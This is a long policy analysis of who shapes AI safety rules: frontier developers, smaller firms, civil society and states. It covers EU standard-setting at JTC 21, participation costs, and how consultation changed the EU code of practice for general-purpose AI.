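# Smaller Actors in Setting AI Safety Norms: Who Takes Part and What It Changes

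## Who decides what counts as AI safety

AI safety rules set out which harms the developer of an AI system has to look for and what it must do when it finds one. Developers write some of these rules for themselves, standards committees and expert drafting groups write others, governments sign declarations at summits, and legislatures pass laws. The largest developers can afford to take part in nearly all of these processes, while small firms, charities, outside testers and most governments have to choose among them.

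Much of the argument is about scope. Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model that can write code, answer medical questions and sort job applications. Nearly everyone in the field would want the company to check whether the model helps a user build a biological weapon. But people in the field disagree about whether a safety rule should also require the company to check if the model ranks applicants with foreign names lower. That check needs different data, different staff and probably a different regulator.

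At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of the most capable general-purpose models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes their declaration, which named deliberate misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The UK, the US and Japan built their AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, around the same idea. Critics replied that the institutes had specialised too narrowly and might neglect fairness and bias. The paper also gives the defence that AI affects every sector, that the agencies already in charge of those sectors can handle most of the effects better, and that the frontier moves fast enough to need a body of its own. On that view, discrimination in hiring is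 a serious problem that the employment regulator should handle instead of a safety institute.

Company heads do not divide into clear camps either. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. In 2023 he said that fears of AI destroying humanity distract from "real risks with this technology" (Fortune, 2023). In September 2026, in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he wrote that cyber attacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are getting better. He also wrote that nobody disputes the need for guardrails, only who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. He has a commercial stake in this, since the companies he wants to keep from writing the rules are his competitors. Still, he is right that the scope of a rule depends a good deal on who drafts it.

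### From company practice to law

People use "norm", "code", "standard" and "law" loosely in this debate, but the terms mean different things. A safety norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about which risks a developer must address and how. A voluntary code is a written set of commitments that companies choose to sign. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body turns a norm into checkable requirements. A law binds companies whether they agree or not, and a public authority can penalise those that break it.

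A single practice, such as testing by outsiders before a model's release, can become each of these in turn. At first, one developer invites an outside group in because it thinks this wise, and it can stop next year. Developers do keep the option to relax their safety practices. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, points out that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to let itself loosen its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If several developers invite testers in, and customers and journalists start asking the others why they have not, outside testing has become a norm.

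The norm becomes a voluntary code when companies sign it. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and Cohere, agreed to permit some independent testing of their models when they endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A technical standard would have to be more specific about what access testers get, which tests they run, what they record, and who is competent to test. Standards committees have finished parts of this. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages AI risk across a system's life, and ISO/IEC 42006, on the competence of the people who audit that management. Measuring the model itself is harder. Fort (2024), in *The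 Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, found that committees had concentrated on terminology and had only begun to work on management processes, with much left to do on measurement and testing.

Fort explains that a standard is voluntary until policymakers refer to it in regulation. The European Union does this formally through harmonised standards. Once the EU cites one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The company can still try to prove compliance another way, but few will want the trouble, so in practice the committee that wrote the standard decides what the law requires.

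Legislation can also come before the detailed norms. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and left much of the detail to a code of practice and to standards committees, so people other than elected politicians are deciding what counts as meeting the Act's duties. A charity that campaigned on the Act but stopped after the vote would have missed many of these decisions.

### Where developers, committees and governments make the rules

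| Forum | Who may attend | Who decides | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Staff, and advisers whom the company invites | Executives and board | A promise the company can rewrite |
| Industry bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Member companies; membership of the planned authority is unsettled | Members | Depends on what members accept |
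| ISO/IEC committee on AI (SC 42) | National delegations | National bodies, with equal votes | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it |
| European committee on AI (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21) | National delegations, plus some consumer, union and small-business organisations without a vote | National bodies, by weighted vote | Voluntary; presumption of compliance once the EU cites the standard |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers, smaller firms, academics and civil society groups that registered | Independent chairs drafted it; the Commission and member states judged it adequate | Companies choose to sign; signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
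| Government institutes | Government staff; developers and researchers by arrangement | The government | No regulatory powers in the UK, US or Japan; the EU AI Office is also a regulator |
| Summits and declarations | Governments, companies and some civil society groups, by invitation | Each signatory for itself | No legal force |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six US companies and the administration | Signatories and the administration | Voluntary commitments with deadlines |
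| Legislatures | Elected members; others lobby or answer consultations | Elected members | Law |

The attendance column records formal rights, which make some forums look more open than they are. Every national delegation to the ISO/IEC committee has the same vote, but a country must first find people to send. ITU reports that civil society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part. Reading the standards can also cost money, since ISO and IEC fund themselves partly by selling them, and Fort notes that most are behind a paywall. The process is also slow for everyone, as ITU says a standard usually takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, which is several generations of models.

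Two of the industry-heavy rows describe arrangements that are new and still changing. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with competitors on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Unnamed people told The Information that the body would have no government oversight and would launch by early 2027, and that nothing about enforcement was settled yet. Stan (2026) relays that report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* without having verified it. The accord has a firmer timetable. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on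 Thursday*.

No company from outside the United States was at that meeting. By contrast, Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain had signed the Paris call, but the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not. States that want a say tend to get one most easily where the result is not binding. The EU is an exception because it can close a large market to a company that ignores its law. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for other mid-sized powers to do the same together. These countries would make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and audits, and prepare a joint position for the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

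### Who is a smaller actor

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A smaller actor is any participant without the money, models or political access of the largest frontier developers. Smaller actors include small firms, less powerful states, civil society and independent evaluators. Civil society means the non-profit groups, unions and consumer or rights organisations that speak for people affected by AI. Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test models or audit a developer's safety practices.

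Cohere is a big company by any ordinary standard, and is "smaller" only in comparison with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Its merger agreement with the German company Aleph Alpha values the two together at roughly $20 billion, Observer reported. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) gives Bloomberg's figure from October 2026, $20.5 billion before new investment, with the Canadian government putting in up to $1.14 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion, counting only the shares already issued. Anthropic is therefore worth between sixty and ninety times as much as Cohere, depending on the count. The Paypers adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking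 a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The same goes for states. Epoch AI estimates that the US and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power (cited in Fortune, 2026), so by that measure Canada, France and Japan are small.

Money is also only one of the three things in the definition, and a respected evaluator may have better access than a company with a much larger budget. METR, for example, is a non-profit that tests frontier models and has none of its own to sell. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is among the possible scientific advisers to the planned industry authority, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

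Small firms and civil society groups are both smaller actors, but they often want opposite things from the same rule. A draft might require outside testing above a compliance threshold, the level of revenue, computing power or capability at which a rule starts to apply. A small developer will usually want the threshold set high enough to exempt it. A rights group may want it low, because a person who loses a job to a biased model is harmed just as much when the vendor is small. Knowing that a drafting committee has doubled its number of "smaller" members is therefore not enough to predict whether the text will become stricter or looser.

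The Paris call drew a similar split. Cohere signed it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had no objection to its content but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The contrast has limits, since he speaks for himself and a company can sign a voluntary declaration and also accept binding law. The two camps are closer on who should set the norms. Gomez said in Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of ensuring that AI is safe. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, ask why such decisions should depend mainly on the judgment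 of firms that gain from moving first. A coalition against the companies that now set the norms could fall apart as soon as it had to draft rules of its own.

### Participation, influence and legitimacy

An actor participates in making a rule when it is present or consulted, and has influence if the rule would have been different without it. Participation is easy to count from attendance lists and published comments, but measuring influence requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a consumer group asks for a complaints procedure and the final text contains one. The group may have changed nothing if three governments had asked for the same thing.

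People can also influence rules that they have no formal role in drafting. 李 relays a claim from unnamed sources that a White House plan for a joint public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. If the claim is accurate, the two executives helped to stop the plan in this way.

Regulatory capture is rule-making that serves the regulated industry, or part of it, over the public. Gomez's example is credit rating. By his account, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three rating firms in 1975, never published criteria by which others could qualify, and still had only three 25 years later; the firms then gave top grades to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The case illustrates the risk of closed lists of approved judges, but it does not establish that AI developers who draft safety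 rules are engaged in regulatory capture. Developers know their own models better than anyone else, and a rule that ignored their knowledge would probably be a bad one. Proof of capture requires evidence that the text favours developers at the public's expense, and not only that many of them took part in drafting it.

People can accept a rule for different reasons. A rule has input legitimacy if the people it affects had a say in it, process legitimacy if the procedure was open, fair and accountable, and output legitimacy if it works well. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt later added process, which she calls "throughput". An industry authority whose tests reliably caught dangerous models would earn output legitimacy even if nobody outside three companies had a vote. A declaration that every country helped to write would have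 input legitimacy, but little output legitimacy if no developer followed it.

Fort thinks there is a trade-off between legitimacy and both speed and expertise. She graded possible groupings of countries for writing frontier safety standards. She rated a club of the eleven signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies, high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. She gave the worldwide membership of the ISO/IEC committee the opposite grades. The grades are her own judgment, not measurements, but if they are even roughly right, wider membership makes standard-setting slower and less expert, and those who prefer expert or industry-led rules have a serious argument.

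Who takes part could affect three outcomes. The first is who stays in the field, which depends on whether small developers can afford to comply and whether independent evaluators can get enough access and income to continue. The second is the quality of decisions, since a wider group may notice hazards that the developers' own staff miss, or may just slow everything down. The third is legitimacy, in each of its senses. One outcome can improve while another gets worse. For example, a testing rule that only trillion-dollar companies can afford might well make their models safer but leave fewer people outside those companies able to check the models' safety.

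## Who can afford a seat on a standards committee

In October 2026, EN 18286:2026 became the first AI standard to gain legal weight in the EU. It covers quality management, meaning a company's written procedures for designing and testing its product, keeping records and dealing with faults after the sale. It applies to companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A company that follows the standard is now presumed to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox.

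JTC 21, the European standards committee on AI, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Even experts who are entitled to take part typically pay for their own travel and hotels.

### The path of one standard

The process began on 22 May 2023, when the European Commission made its request to CEN and CENELEC, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions, and much of what outsiders know about JTC 21 comes from her inquiry. In February 2026, the Commission told her that before it sends such a request, it consults four EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. A start-up or charity that wants to influence the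 request has to go through one of them or lobby the Commission directly.

Experts can join JTC 21 through national standards bodies. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained the process to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, for its January 2025 investigation *Bias baked in*. An expert's employer pays a membership fee to a national body, then asks for a place in the national delegation. A "mirror committee" in each country agrees the position its delegation takes to JTC 21. A company with offices in ten countries can join ten national bodies, while a small German firm joins just DIN. An expert recalled people from seven countries voicing much the same opinion, all of whom turned out to have the same line manager. That account comes from one anonymous source, but Dornier also said she had seen one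 company's experts defend each other's comments from different national delegations.

A few countries publish their committee membership lists, and companies are the largest group on each. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French committee and civil society 4%. In the UK, two of 89 members came from civil society, and in the Netherlands 30 of 52 came from industry. Fewer people do the work than the long lists suggest. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write anything.

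Experts write the standards in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers rather than for a country. Participants need time and a text to offer. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, said that drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and so shape the standard's framework. This need not be sinister. Somebody has to supply the first draft, and a company that has run a quality system for years already has one, while a charity would have to write its own from scratch.

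Once a standard has been drafted, it goes to public enquiry, when anyone may comment through a national body. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that the enquiry on the quality management standard would open within weeks. Commenting is the cheapest way to take part, though a useful comment still requires someone who can read a technical draft clause by clause and propose replacement wording. The working group then goes through the comments, and commenters without an expert in the group have nobody there to argue their case.

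Normally, the national bodies then hold a formal vote, and the Commission checks the result before citing the standard. After citation, the European Parliament and member states can still formally object. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That was three years and five months after the request.

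### What a year of taking part might cost

The table compares a ten-person firm that follows one standard with a 10,000-person company that has a standards team. All the figures are assumptions except the length of the plenary meetings. The Stavanger meeting in May 2025 lasted four days, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*, and so did the Copenhagen meeting that November, according to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

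| Assumed yearly item | Ten-person firm | Company of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Working-group calls | 26 calls of 2 hours: 52 hours | Part of the team's job |
| Reading drafts and writing comments | 100 hours | Part of the team's job |
| National committee meetings | 10 meetings of 2 hours: 20 hours | Part of the team's job |
| Plenary meetings | One, five days with travel: 40 hours | Two, with three people at each |
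| Total staff time | 212 hours | Three full-time staff: 5,100 hours |
| Staff cost at €70 an hour | €14,840 | €357,000 |
| National membership at €1,500 each | One country: €1,500 | Five countries: €7,500 |
| Travel at €1,500 a person per meeting | €1,500 | €9,000 |
| Total cost | €17,840 | €373,500 |
| Share of all working hours (1,700 a person) | 1.2% | 0.03% |

On these numbers the large company spends about 21 times as much money, but the small firm gives up about 40 times as large a share of its working time. Staff time makes up 83% of the small firm's bill, so waiving the national body's fee would cut the total by only 8%. That total covers just one standard, and JTC 21 had several dozen items on its list in late 2024. Following five of them, with a separate working group for each, would take about 820 hours, or half of one employee's year. In a firm of ten, that employee is probably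 a senior engineer or a founder.

The limited evidence from participants fits this picture. Most of the experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) said civil society faces prohibitive barriers, including the time commitment, an opaque and complex process, and the dominance of industry voices. The institute, a British research body, warned that it had spoken to only a small number of people. It had trouble finding more because the names of JTC 21's experts are mostly secret. At its workshop for civil society groups, few participants knew enough about standards and AI to contribute with confidence.

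Those interviews date from before the AI Act became law, and the membership figures below suggest that some things have changed since. The complaint about time remains, though. In slides for a CEN and CENELEC event in January 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) still wrote that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. Businesses complain as well. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, 2025) lists an imbalance of participation and influence on the committees among the main challenges for companies that provide AI systems. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI association, so he has a stake in the rules, but a different one from a campaign group's.

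### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a membership list, so Corporate Europe Observatory built its own, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. It found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

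The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so Corporate Europe Observatory's list was incomplete, and the group could not confirm everyone's membership. It saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online. That seems optimistic, since consultants have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee that civil servants lack. If consultants do report their membership more often, the 55% figure is somewhat too high.

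In March 2025, however, JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness surveyed the experts, and the European Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The Commission gives no response rate or breakdown, and the full results are on a platform that outsiders cannot open. Two months before the survey, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

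The two counts may differ less than they appear to. Corporations alone made up 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's list. If many consultants described themselves as "independent" in the survey, both results could be right, and the dispute would be about whom the consultants work for. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly, and at JTC 21 meetings participants hear only a speaker's name and country.

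The committee has also grown. CADE reports that it had more than 300 experts from 24 countries at the time of the Stavanger plenary, and that over 1,000 more people sat on the national mirror committees. In its answers of January 2025, the European Commission (2025) said that rights experts were taking part much more than in work on other product safety rules. It named the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, among others. That is a real change, although rights experts usually take little part in such work.

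### Seats without votes

A 2012 EU regulation gives four kinds of interest a right to representation in European standard-setting. Small Business Standards (SBS) speaks for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers and ECOS for the environment. These organisations are called "Annex III" bodies, after the part of the regulation that describes them. They can attend, propose text and comment, but they cannot vote.

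Annex III bodies can also issue a formal opinion on a draft. ETUC calls this "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and says it rarely uses the option. An Annex III body that wants votes has to win them country by country. ETUC points out that it does not have 34 experts to send, one for each member of CEN and CENELEC.

The EU pays for much of their work. On average the Commission gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, while SBS received €1.65 million in grants for specific projects. The Commission's own evaluation found that these grants offset most of the bodies' costs. But the grants fund work on standards for every kind of product. At the rates assumed in the table above, ETUC's grant would pay for about three people, as many as the large company has working on AI alone.

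Within JTC 21 the four have used their rights unevenly. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly observes. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, which it founded with SBS in January 2023. The task group publishes a newsletter because outsiders cannot read the committee's papers. SBS, an organisation for small firms, has the strongest position. It convenes Working Group 2, which handles the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, including EN 18286. Convenors have considerable power because they decide when their group has reached consensus.

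It is harder to establish whether this changed the text. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating bodies, and their code of conduct forbids participants to name other attendees without consent. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference, but outsiders cannot match a union's comment to a clause in the final standard. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* listed access to agendas, minutes and membership among the matters still to be settled. In November the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had argued that drafts are not yet law and that releasing them would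 harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

### Texts that arrive from ISO and IEC

European committees often start from an international text. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted from IEC. By July 2026, SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. More than a third of the drafts on JTC 21's list in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts.

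When JTC 21 adopts such a text, its members can still comment, but others have already settled the structure and definitions. The Annex III bodies have no automatic right to attend ISO or IEC meetings, and Dornier said that attending those too would mean doubling their resources. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and corporate employees convened many of its working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory could find an editor for seven ISO/IEC drafts, and six of those drafts had an editor from a company.

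There are still good reasons to borrow standards. A company that sells in Europe, Canada and Japan, even a small exporter, would rather follow one standard than three. A shared text also saves a committee from redoing years of work.

SC 42 had already produced its own management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use it as its quality management standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited the ISO/IEC text was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management standard. Other experts thought ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, explained that it is about an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act is about products. The Commission objected to its definition of risk, which covers risk to the organisation, while the Act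 is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert who sat on both committees said that a company using the ISO/IEC definition could have weighed harm to people against lost profit.

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line and kept what fitted. This is the clearest result consumer and labour groups can point to in the AI drafts, because the standard now starts from the risks they care about. But the outcome might have been the same without them, since the Commission had the power to refuse citation and had made its view plain. The expert added that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition until the question came up in JTC 21, which suggests that a wider membership, or at least a legal duty to protect rights, made people look at it again.

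### The case for leaving it to the experts

The Commission and the standards bodies have a serious reply to the charge of industry control. Turning a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into something a company can check requires people who have built such systems, most of whom work in industry. Companies are also the main users of the finished standard, and a standard they cannot apply protects nobody. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, the Commission answered that such rules would bar every company that provides AI systems and so deprive the committee of much of the knowledge it needs.

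Standards bodies also decide by consensus, which means that no important group has a sustained objection, so a majority cannot simply outvote a union or a small firm in the working group. As an outside check, seven Commission officials are registered as observers at JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

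This defence is strongest on technical questions, such as whether two laboratories running the same test would get the same result. It is weaker on how much risk to a job applicant's rights is acceptable, since engineers have no special authority on that. Consensus also protects objectors only as long as someone keeps attending to maintain the objection, and the table suggests who can do that for three years. Hallensleben himself said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups mobilise everything they can.

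### Drafting against the clock

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, but by then slides in the Council of the EU's files put delivery of the first ones in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The slides attributed the delay to technical difficulty, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who were new to drafting. There were many new experts partly because the process is open. But the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which smaller actors did not begin, by itself delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large companies of deliberately stalling, but offered no proof.

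JTC 21 was not especially slow for a standards committee. Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that the average European standard takes around six years, which the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut to four. EN 18286 took less than the six-year average. The problem was that the AI Act set its deadlines before anyone had written the standards.

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new projects outside the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They accepted, however, that some of the proposed projects met a market need. In mid-October they told JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish the six most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then see those drafts for information and final comments. The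 boards also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version.

The measures especially disadvantage smaller actors. Limiting a group to people who are already active favours those who could afford to be active and shuts out the newcomers the inclusiveness work had brought in. If a charity can only manage to join at the enquiry, its comment may have no effect on the version that companies will use first. National bodies lose their last chance to vote a text down.

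Some insiders also objected. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that the leaders of several AI standards projects wanted the consensus process back and opposed handing drafts to handpicked experts. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reported warnings from committee members that the changes could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the Annex III bodies, that the enquiry remained open to everyone, and that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They may well have had little choice, given the legal deadline, but the consensus procedure they shortened was also their main answer to the complaint about corporate dominance.

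The EU has postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The same article reports a twelve-month delay, to 2 August 2028, for the rules on AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* links the change to the missing standards and guidance, which had made the original date unrealistic for many businesses. That date might have been postponed even with timely standards, but without them it was very hard to defend. Kilian had found that companies needed at least twelve months to put the standards into practice, but the original timetable left them about six.

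The delay is mostly a relief for small developers, who get more time to read and apply rules they had little part in writing. But those rules will not yet protect someone rejected by a biased hiring system in the summer of 2027.

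## What consultation changed in the EU code for general-purpose AI

No harmonised standard exists yet for general-purpose models, so the EU is using a code of practice in the meantime. The code is a better case than JTC 21 for studying influence because its drafters published every version and explained many of their changes.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, chose thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the office picked them for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests. One of the groups dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern nearly every provider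 of a general-purpose model. The other three covered how developers of the most capable models should assess risks, reduce them and organise themselves internally.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, put the number of participants in the first round at nearly 1,400, so the usual figure of 1,000 is approximate.

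The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. They received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants had little time to comment. The second draft came out on 19 December with comments due by 15 January, and the third allowed nineteen days for reading and response. These deadlines were manageable for a company with a policy department but harder for the many charities that had one or two people following the whole process.

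### Who could talk to the drafters

The companies that develop general-purpose models, which the AI Act calls providers, also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission explained that the code was mainly addressed to these companies, and it promised to share high-level minutes with all the other participants.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, investigated the process in early 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on their interviews with people from the free-expression group Article 19, the think tank Pour Demain, the Future of Life Institute and the European Writers' Council, along with others who asked for anonymity. It also draws on confidential lobby papers by Meta, Google and Microsoft, and a paper that the employers' federation BusinessEurope sent to a Swedish ministry.

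US companies made up nearly half of the reported list for the provider workshops, with fifteen places. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said that they never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool, and voted for one another's questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, though they could react with emojis. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 recalled officials telling them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

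The claim that everyone else could do little more than upvote questions fairly describes these meetings, but it is too strong for the process as a whole, because the same organisations could apply for speaking slots and send written comments on every draft. They lacked the back-and-forth that companies had in workshops, where a chair who doubted an objection could ask a follow-up question. Survey responses did not allow for that.

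A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity through the same channels, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of the provider workshops. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, with some 350 organisations against a little over thirty companies on the workshop list.

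The investigation has clear limits. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its report does not give the number of interviews and quotes no interviewee from a model provider. The Commission had not answered the group's questions before publication. The report cites no record of what companies told the chairs in the workshops, so it can show that access was unequal but not what effect that access had. It also came out before the code was revised again for the final version.

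In June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups had also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024 while it was working on the code. Sources told the investigators that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Whoever writes such a summary can influence which objections the chairs notice. But the investigators gave no example of a slanted summary, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said ties like Wavestone's do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

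### How researchers trace influence

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), the political scientist Andreas Dür described three ways to measure the influence of lobbying. A researcher can record what each participant wanted and check whose wishes the final text comes closest to, which he calls preference attainment. A researcher can also use process tracing, reconstructing the steps of a decision from documents, dates and interviews. The third method is to ask well-informed people which participants had influence, and it depends on how good their judgment is.

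For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of policymaking in the United States, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might steer regulation towards their own interests. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence through academic research. These are expert impressions, and the study does not measure how much any rule changed. But if companies have most of their influence on the agenda, comparing drafts will miss much of it because it is already in the first draft.

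Comparing drafts can also make a participant look more powerful than it is. If a company asks for twenty changes and gets twelve, its success rate is 60%. But the chairs might have made ten of those changes anyway, because the law required them or several governments had asked for the same thing. In that case, the company changed only two provisions. A company can also raise its success rate by asking only for what it expects to get. And if a charity persuades the chairs to keep a clause, the comparison won't show its influence, because the clause doesn't change.

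The best evidence of what consultation changed in the code would come from comparing the survey responses with each draft line by line, but the Commission holds the responses and researchers have to request access. The drafts, the chairs' notes on their changes, a few leaked papers and some public letters are enough to follow how individual provisions changed, though conclusions about what caused the changes need some caution.

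| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | One of six named systemic risks | Mandatory | Only if foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities | Part of a starting list; company decides whether the risk is systemic |
| Child sexual abuse material | Not among the six | Second tier, "for consideration" | Same conditions as discrimination | Same treatment as discrimination |
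| Outside testing before release | A commitment with little detail on who may test | Required for some risks | Required for all identified risks, with exemptions | Required, with two exemptions |
| Easier duties for small providers | General principle | General principle | Some specific options | Principle kept and extended to somewhat larger firms |
| Copyright checks on other people's datasets | Due diligence | Due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No separate measure |

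### Discrimination and child abuse material

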